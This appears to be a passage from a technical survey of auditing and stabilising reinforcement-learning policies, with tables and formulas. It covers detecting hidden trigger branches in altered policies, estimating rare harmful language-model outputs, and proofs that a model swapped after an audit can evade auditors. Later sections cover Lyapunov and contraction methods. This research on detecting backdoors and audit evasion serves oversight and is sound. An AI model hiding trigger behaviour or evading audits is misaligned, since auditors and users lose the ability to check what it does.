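| 1,024 | 921 | 924 | 12 |

The hospital robot's two corridors are like the grid, since one look at the pharmacy door is enough to tell which route the robot takes. A robot that sounds its horn outside only one bedroom is like the hidden branches. Shihab and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such hard cases.

### When the answers are noisy

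A stochastic policy may give a different answer each time, so an auditor who sees only its sampled actions has to query each state repeatedly. In Shihab and colleagues' noisy version, there are $M$ candidate trigger states. A normal policy draws its actions from the same distribution $p_0$ in all of them, while an altered policy uses a different distribution $p_1$ in just one. The information in each sample from the altered state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, $\beta=\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$. To tell reliably whether the policy is altered, the auditor needs a number of samples of at least the order of

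$$\frac{M}{\beta}$$

This is because the auditor doesn't know which state was altered. If $n$ samples are spread over $M$ states, the altered state gets about $n/M$ of them, which carry about $n\beta/M$ units of information. The auditor can't reach a reliable verdict until that total is a reasonable fraction of 1.

Shihab and colleagues applied the formula to policies trained to steer the four-legged Ant robot through a maze and to others trained to play a simplified Breakout. They measured how random the policies' actions were, then inserted a change of known size. The last column of the table gives the estimated amount of testing needed for a practical search, which has to avoid false alarms across many candidates.

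| Policy and change | Candidate triggers | Information per sample | $M/\beta$ | Practical search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze robot, actions shifted by 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 14,979 |
| Maze robot, actions shifted by 0.1 | 160 | 0.02 | 8,000 | 203,007 |
| Maze robot, actions shifted by 0.5 | 160 | 0.5 | 320 | 8,121 |
| Breakout, preferred action swapped | 100 | 3.61 | 28 | 639 |
| Breakout, preferred action swapped | 10,000 | 3.61 | 2,773 | 127,688 |

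For the robot, $\beta$ is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\Delta$ is the shift and $\sigma$ is the policy's normal spread of about 0.5. A shift one-fifth as large therefore takes 25 times as many samples to detect. The researchers calculated these sample counts and checked them with simulated detectors. The results don't show that trained robots contain such triggers.

The figures of 28 and 2,773 for Breakout are too low to be useful. An auditor who takes 28 samples can check at most 28 of the 100 screens, and so misses the altered one at least 72% of the time. When each sample is this informative, the number of places to check matters more than the noise. For the robot, most of the samples are needed because of noise. An auditor who could read the network's average action directly would need only one query per candidate.

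### What makes the search easier

Access to a policy's internals can reduce the number of samples needed much further. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the weights of open language models to create versions that were more likely to give harmful answers. They then sampled from these versions and applied the importance-sampling correction described in the last section. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

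But each estimate applies to only one prompt, and a small change in wording can greatly change the estimate. One rewording raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues report that estimates from one group of prompts accurately predicted the worst case in another. That test was fairly easy because they had randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the two groups, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request they had already tested.

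Srivastava proves that a *probe*, a detector that reads the network's internal state, can overcome the problem of rare triggers. The theorem also requires samples from deployment, which may be more valuable than the probe. With a probe that is right 95% of the time on both triggers and ordinary inputs, the formula requires about 49,000 deployment samples to estimate the average harm to within five percentage points. A tester who could run the policy on deployment inputs and score the results would need only about 740 for the same guarantee. A probe is more useful for finding inputs to examine closely than for estimating average harm.

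Cooperation from the policy's owner can also reduce the testing each auditor has to do. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes one arrangement in which the owner evaluates a public sample of about $1/g^2$ cases once, where $g$ is the margin that matters to the auditor. Each auditor can then verify the claimed statistics by evaluating only about $1/g$ of those cases. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of 0.01 means 100 evaluations instead of 10,000. But these checks cover overall statistics, which would hardly be affected by an odd branch reached in one run in a million.

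Even with a trusted reference policy that takes action 0 everywhere, an auditor still has to find the branch where the deployed policy does something else. The reference is more useful in training, where the developer can penalise distance from it as described earlier, but excluding policies that rarely differ from it takes a strong penalty. With 1,000 hidden branches, two candidates' occupancy measures are about 0.0013 apart. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the developer accepts a shortfall of 0.01, the penalty strength has to be about 8 to exclude the other candidates, or about 80 with 10,000 branches.

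The auditor also needs fewer queries if the developer can show that most of the candidate policies could not have come out of training. If only ten of the 1,000 could have, nine queries are enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study the opposite extreme. In their setting, a company may replace its model after an audit as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They prove that if the company's type of model can fit any data, no way of choosing the queries protects against this better than random sampling, because an answer about one input reveals nothing about the others. Their experiments on classifiers confirmed that more flexible models are harder to audit.

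A very simple policy can be easy to audit completely. Suppose each of the Walker's six torques were a weighted sum of its 24 observations plus a constant. The auditor could record the torques for 25 suitable sets of observations, solve for every weight and constant, and then know what the policy does in every possible state, including those it never reached in training. For a neural network with thousands of weights, a few tests can't establish what the policy does in untested states unless its design or training limits how it can behave there.

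## Can policies be trained or built to behave predictably?

Developers can restrict what a policy does in states that nobody tested, but some methods give much stronger assurance than others. Some add a penalty during training that makes steadier behaviour more likely. Others prove that a robot will settle from every starting state in some region, as long as the proof uses a correct model of the robot.

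### Penalizing futures that spread apart

In 2024, Young and Pugeault added such a penalty to Dreamer V3, the algorithm that practises on imagined runs. Dreamer V3's model of the environment is slightly random, so it can imagine several different futures from the same state. The modified algorithm imagines three and penalizes the policy for how far they spread:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t)+\mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big]$$

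$S_t$ stands for the three predicted states at step $t$, and $H_t$ for the model's three internal summaries of the run so far. Training lowers the total loss, so the policy has to balance reward against keeping the three imagined runs close together. Each imagined run lasts 15 steps. At an exponent of 0.16, a gap between runs grows about elevenfold over those steps, so a policy that amplifies small differences incurs a large penalty.

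| Task | Score without and with the penalty | Exponent without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a target | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 |
| Balance a pole | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 |
| Swing up a pole | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 |
| Walker, standing | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 |
| Walker, walking | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 |
| Walker, running | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 |
| Cheetah, running | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 |

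Only the first task became stable. The standing Walker improved a lot. A gap of 0.0001 now takes about 141 steps to grow to 1, up from 55. By the same calculation, the walking Walker gained only eight or nine steps. The Cheetah improved slightly but lost about 8% of its reward. The exponent for swinging up a pole rose. At an exponent of 0.015, a gap grows by only a quarter in 15 steps, so there was little growth for the penalty to measure in that task. With three seeds per task, the rise could also be chance.

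The researchers then added random noise, which was not present in training, to every observation. The penalized policies did significantly better than ordinary Dreamer V3 on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two. The standing Walker task showed no clear improvement, although its exponent had fallen the most, while the pole swing-up task improved even though its exponent had risen. The penalty can evidently help a policy withstand noise, but the change in the exponent poorly predicted which tasks would benefit.

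The method requires an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and Young and Pugeault warn that the method may work less well when that model is inaccurate. An overconfident model would be a particular problem, because if its three predicted futures always coincided, the penalty would be zero however chaotic the real closed loop was.

### Following the policy's best run

GIFT, which Young and Pugeault published in April 2026, fine-tunes a policy that has already learned its task, and it works with any training algorithm. It runs the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states and keeps the observations from the run with the highest total reward as a reference. Training then continues with a new reward that replaces the original.

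At each step, the software finds the reference observation closest to the robot's current observation $o_t$. The target $\tau(o_t)$ is the observation that came next in the reference run, and the reward depends on how close the robot gets to it:

$$\hat R(o_t,o_{t+1})=\frac{1}{\big(\kappa\,\|o_{t+1}-\tau(o_t)\|\big)^2+1}$$

The researchers set $\kappa$ to about 2.4, so the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0.15 at a distance of 1. Unlike the humanoid's original walking reward, this one covers every number in the observation, including the positions of the arms.

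| Task | SAC score | SAC exponent | PPO score | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 976 → 974 | 0.066 → 0.005 | 961 → 904 | 0.046 → 0.053 |
| Walker, running | 759 → 735 | 0.084 → 0.011 | 656 → 635 | 0.107 → 0.064 |
| Humanoid, standing | 937 → 962 | 0.065 → 0.006 | 84 → 13 | 0.012 → 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walking | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 | 28 → 4 | 0.012 → 0.005 |
| Humanoid, running | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 | 12 → 8 | 0.010 → 0.006 |

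With SAC, the walking humanoid's exponent fell by a factor of 56, and its score rose slightly. Most of SAC's remaining exponents are no larger than the expected error of a 1,000-step estimate, so these robots may no longer be chaotic.

An exponent near zero is probably the best GIFT can achieve for walking. If a push leaves the robot half a stride ahead, the closest reference observation is also half a stride ahead. The robot gets full reward by continuing from there, so returning to its old timing would not increase its reward.

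PPO gained far less. Its exponents fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.2 on five of the six tasks, including the standing Walker, and rose slightly for the walking Walker. Its score fell on all five tasks in the table. The paper claims that GIFT cuts the exponent about tenfold for both algorithms without harming performance. That is too general, though it holds reasonably well for SAC, which was already good at most of these tasks.

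The difference probably comes from the reference run. PPO's walking humanoid scored 28 out of 1,000, so even its best run was probably poor, and fine-tuning taught the policy to repeat it. Young and Pugeault also note that a robot that starts far from the reference may fail to reach it, and that some references pass through states that are hard to control.

### Making updates less erratic

A steady policy can still change abruptly when its developer trains it further. Tang and Berseth penalize such changes in the network's outputs. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, instead compute many possible next updates to a single policy, each from a different random batch of experience, and measure the return after each one. A wide spread in these returns means that the policy's performance depends heavily on which batch it was last trained on.

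Measuring this spread throughout training would take too much computation, so their method relies on a substitute. PPO's critic normally predicts only the average return from a state $s_t$. They replace it with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, $Z(s_t)$, and adjust PPO's estimate of how much better than average an action was:

$$\hat A_t\leftarrow\hat A_t-w\,\mathrm{Kurt}\big(Z(s_t)\big)$$

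Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Rare, extreme returns make it large. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Robot | Spread of returns, ordinary PPO | Spread with the kurtosis penalty | Correlation between critic and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 | 0.20 |
| Ant | 106 | 77 | 0.49 |
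| Hopper | 234 | 58 | 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 | 0.74 |

The penalty narrowed the spread by about 75% for Walker2D and Hopper while keeping similar returns, but widened it by 56% for HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues argue that the penalty helps where the critic tracks the returns badly. This fits HalfCheetah but doesn't explain why Hopper improved so much more than Ant, since the correlation between critic and returns is almost the same for both. The penalty also subtracts the same amount from every action in a given state, so it doesn't directly favour one action over another. They leave a formal theory to future work.

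### Agents whose model or tools change

A deployed language model often differs slightly from the one its developer trained, because operators save money by removing parts of the network (pruning) or storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that agents trained by reinforcement learning tolerate these changes poorly. Removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer cut a small model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, from 57% to 2%.

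The method multiplies the signals in these channels by random noise during training, with less noise in the channels where it would do the most harm. The trained agent succeeded on 60% of tasks when unaltered, 56% with its weights stored in six bits, and only 12% with 20% of the channels removed. An agent trained in the ordinary way succeeded on 45% with six-bit weights. Applying equal noise to every channel gave worse results than adding none. The experiment measured success rates, so it doesn't show whether the agent takes the same path in repeated runs.

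An agent's tools can also change. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) describes two policies that earn the same reward in training, one by reading the descriptions of its tools and the other by recognising their names. Only the first still works when someone renames a tool. Training on many renamed versions helps less than one might expect, because the reward is calculated separately for each version, and the agent can learn a shortcut that works for all of them but fails on a new kind of change.

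Their method therefore shows the agent the same task with two sets of tools. In the second set, the tools have new names and a new order, and each has an inferior copy beside it. The training penalizes any difference between the probabilities the agent gives to equivalent tools. New kinds of change to the tools cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained agent by nearly 25%. The method recovered 10.5% without reducing accuracy on the original tools, so more than half of the loss remained. The method also requires the developer to know which tools are equivalent.

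### Lyapunov functions

None of the methods so far can rule out a bad surprise. A *Lyapunov function* can rule out one kind, in which the robot fails to settle at its target. The function gives every state $s$ a number $V(s)$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(s)>0\ \text{ and }\ V(s_{t+1})<V(s_t)\ \text{ for every state except the target}$$

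The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl behaves this way, because friction keeps reducing it until the marble rests at the bottom. Unlike a Lyapunov exponent, which researchers estimate from sample runs, a Lyapunov function has to meet its condition in every state of a region.

In a closed loop with the rule $s_{t+1}=s_t^3$, a run from 0.9 continues to 0.73, 0.39 and 0.06, while a run from 1.1 continues to 1.33, 2.36 and 13.1. The function $V(s)=s^2$ falls at every step if the state starts between −1 and 1. That range is the *region of attraction*, which *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) defines as the set of starting states from which a system is guaranteed to converge to its target. For a complicated robot, developers usually certify a smaller region inside the region of attraction, made up of all states where $V$ is below some level. Because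 $V$ only falls, a run that starts in the certified region can't leave it.

A policy that maximizes discounted return may still be unstable, and therefore have no Lyapunov function. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the example of the rule $s_{t+1}=2s_t+a_t$ with a penalty of $s_t^2+a_t^2$ at each step. The best policy brings the state to zero only if the discount factor is above one third. With a discount factor of 0.25, much lower than developers normally use, the best policy lets the state grow by about 22% per step, because the penalty for stopping the growth now would be larger than the heavily discounted penalties later.

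### Certifying a trained policy

Long and colleagues build a candidate for $V$ from the critic's predictions of future reward, plus a correction that another neural network learns. They also relax the condition. $V$ may rise on some steps, as long as a weighted average of its next $M$ values is lower than its present one:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i\,V(s_{t+i})<V(s_t)$$

The weights $\sigma_i$ must average at least 1. This relaxed condition suits a pendulum with a weak motor, which has to swing back and forth to gather speed before it can reach the top. The condition still guarantees that the pendulum gets there, but the pendulum may temporarily leave the certified region on the way, which could matter if someone is standing just outside it.

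The condition held for trained policies in all 10,000 random states checked on a pendulum and all one million checked on a pole on a cart. By the rule of three, even after a million checks without a violation, about three states in a million could still violate the condition, so this is strong evidence but not a proof.

Long and colleagues trained some controllers together with a certificate and used a program to check every state in a region. Looking three steps ahead instead of one doubled the certified region for a pendulum and enlarged it by about 10% for a simplified flying robot whose state has six numbers, but the checks took longer. The researchers have not applied the method to a humanoid. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact checks are hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. *Learning and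 Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) still left higher-dimensional systems to future work.

Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, certify policies that turn or move an object to a goal. Their $V$ is the sum of squared distances $\ell$ from the goal over the rest of the run:

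$$V(s_t)=\ell(s_t)^2+V(s_{t+1})$$

The sum loses one term at every step, so it always falls. If the policy is stable at the goal, the sum is finite only for starting states from which the policy reaches it. A neural network learns to approximate the sum.

The method works only if the policy comes to rest exactly at the goal. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so the researchers subtract a constant from each policy's output. Nine of their 48 policies still failed the stability test, including all six that SAC and TD3 had trained to control both position and orientation in three dimensions. Those six had settled near the goal without reaching it, and a developer could easily overlook this if the score was good.

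The researchers also simulated faulty motors that push in slightly wrong directions. In 21 of 32 such cases, the region they had computed for healthy motors no longer met the conditions for a guarantee, even though every simulated run from it still reached the goal. They could recompute the region without retraining the policy. Each calculation took 2.5 to 6.7 hours, while estimating the region directly from long simulations took 18 to 48 minutes. They proved the result only for rotation in a plane, where the state is a single angle. In the harder cases they relied on samples and a search for counterexamples, which is slower and more thorough than plain simulation but does not amount to a proof.

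### Making runs converge on each other

A walking robot never comes to rest, so a guarantee that it will reach a fixed point is of little use. *Contraction* requires instead that any two runs $a$ and $b$ approach each other:

$$\|s_t^a-s_t^b\|\le\beta\,\alpha^t\,\|s_0^a-s_0^b\|,\qquad 0\le\alpha<1$$

The gap may grow at first, by a factor of up to $\beta$, but must then shrink exponentially. A contracting loop can't be chaotic, because its maximal Lyapunov exponent is at most $\ln\alpha$, which is negative.

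In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) train a second network alongside the policy to find a measure of distance that keeps shrinking. Training penalizes both networks whenever the distance shrinks too slowly. The second network uses information that only the simulator has, such as the robot's exact position, but the finished policy doesn't need it. In a handstand test, a four-legged robot trained this way stayed inside a small circle, while robots trained with ordinary PPO and two other methods left the circle and eventually the platform. The researchers also report that the method withstood strong disturbances on a physical robot.

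The word "certified" needs some care, because the mathematical condition has to hold in every state, but the penalty applies only to states that the robot meets in training. The theory also assumes smooth motion, which every footstep interrupts.

*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) combines contraction with a learned model of the robot. It reports better path tracking than comparable methods in simulation and on real robots, even when the model has errors.

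### Controllers that training cannot destabilize

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds stability into the controller. The method starts with a simple controller that already keeps the system stable, then adds a correction from a neural network to its action. The network's only input is the surprise, which is the difference between each sensor reading and a model's prediction of it. The network is designed so that the effect of any past surprise dies away, whatever its weights, so an ordinary training algorithm can search for higher reward without ever producing an unstable controller.

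In one test, the researchers compared this design with a similar network that received the raw readings, training both on 100-second runs. The second network's policies seemed stable for that long but became unstable in longer runs, while the new design stayed stable. In another test, the controllers had to balance poles of unknown mass. In long runs, a standard network added to the same simple controller failed with light poles, even though its training had included them. The new design worked across the whole range of masses. All the test systems were small, with at most four numbers in the state.

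Barbara and colleagues also found a limit to their guarantee. They describe a simple system in which a constant, unmeasured disturbance makes two runs settle into different motions, so the loop no longer contracts. The runs still stay within a bounded distance of each other, and the bound grows with the size of the disturbance.

Each guarantee depends on a description of the world that someone has to get right.

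| Method | Guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues' certificates | Runs from a certified region reach the target | Known equations with no randomness, and a policy that observes the full state |
| Tariq and colleagues' regions | An already trained policy reaches its goal | The robot carries out each movement exactly, and the developer has identified any motor fault |
| ContractionPPO | Simulated runs converge on each other | Smooth equations, limited disturbances, and a simulator close to the real robot |
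| Barbara and colleagues' design | The loop stays stable whatever the network learns | A controller that is already stable, and a model that is exact apart from disturbances |

### The price of predictability

The loss in reward can be small if the policy is already good. After GIFT, SAC's scores fell by at most about 3% on the five tasks in the table. Other methods can reduce reward more, as evolution strategies did on Ant with varied starting states.

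Lost adaptability is harder to measure. A reference run shows one way of doing a task, at one speed. If a policy earns reward only for following that run, training does not favour learning a second route or a faster gait. Young and Pugeault tested their fine-tuned policies only on the original tasks, so nobody knows how well they would perform on a new one.

*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that this kind of penalty should aim for more stable, less random exploration, not predictable motion. It cites evidence that neural networks generalise best when trained on the border between order and chaos. That evidence concerns how a network's weights change in training, so it is a weak argument against predictable robot motion. But an agent that avoids every uncertain outcome while learning could miss better ways to do its task.

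A method that makes behaviour predictable can also preserve bad behaviour, such as the hospital robot's tendency to push against a closed door. Developers should look for such behaviour before fine-tuning with GIFT, because it replaces the original reward with an instruction to repeat what the policy already does.

Stability also doesn't stop two seeds from producing different policies. GIFT might help, because its formula doesn't require the reference run to come from the policy being fine-tuned. A company that retrains its Walker could use a run of the old policy as the reference for the new one, although Young and Pugeault did not test this.
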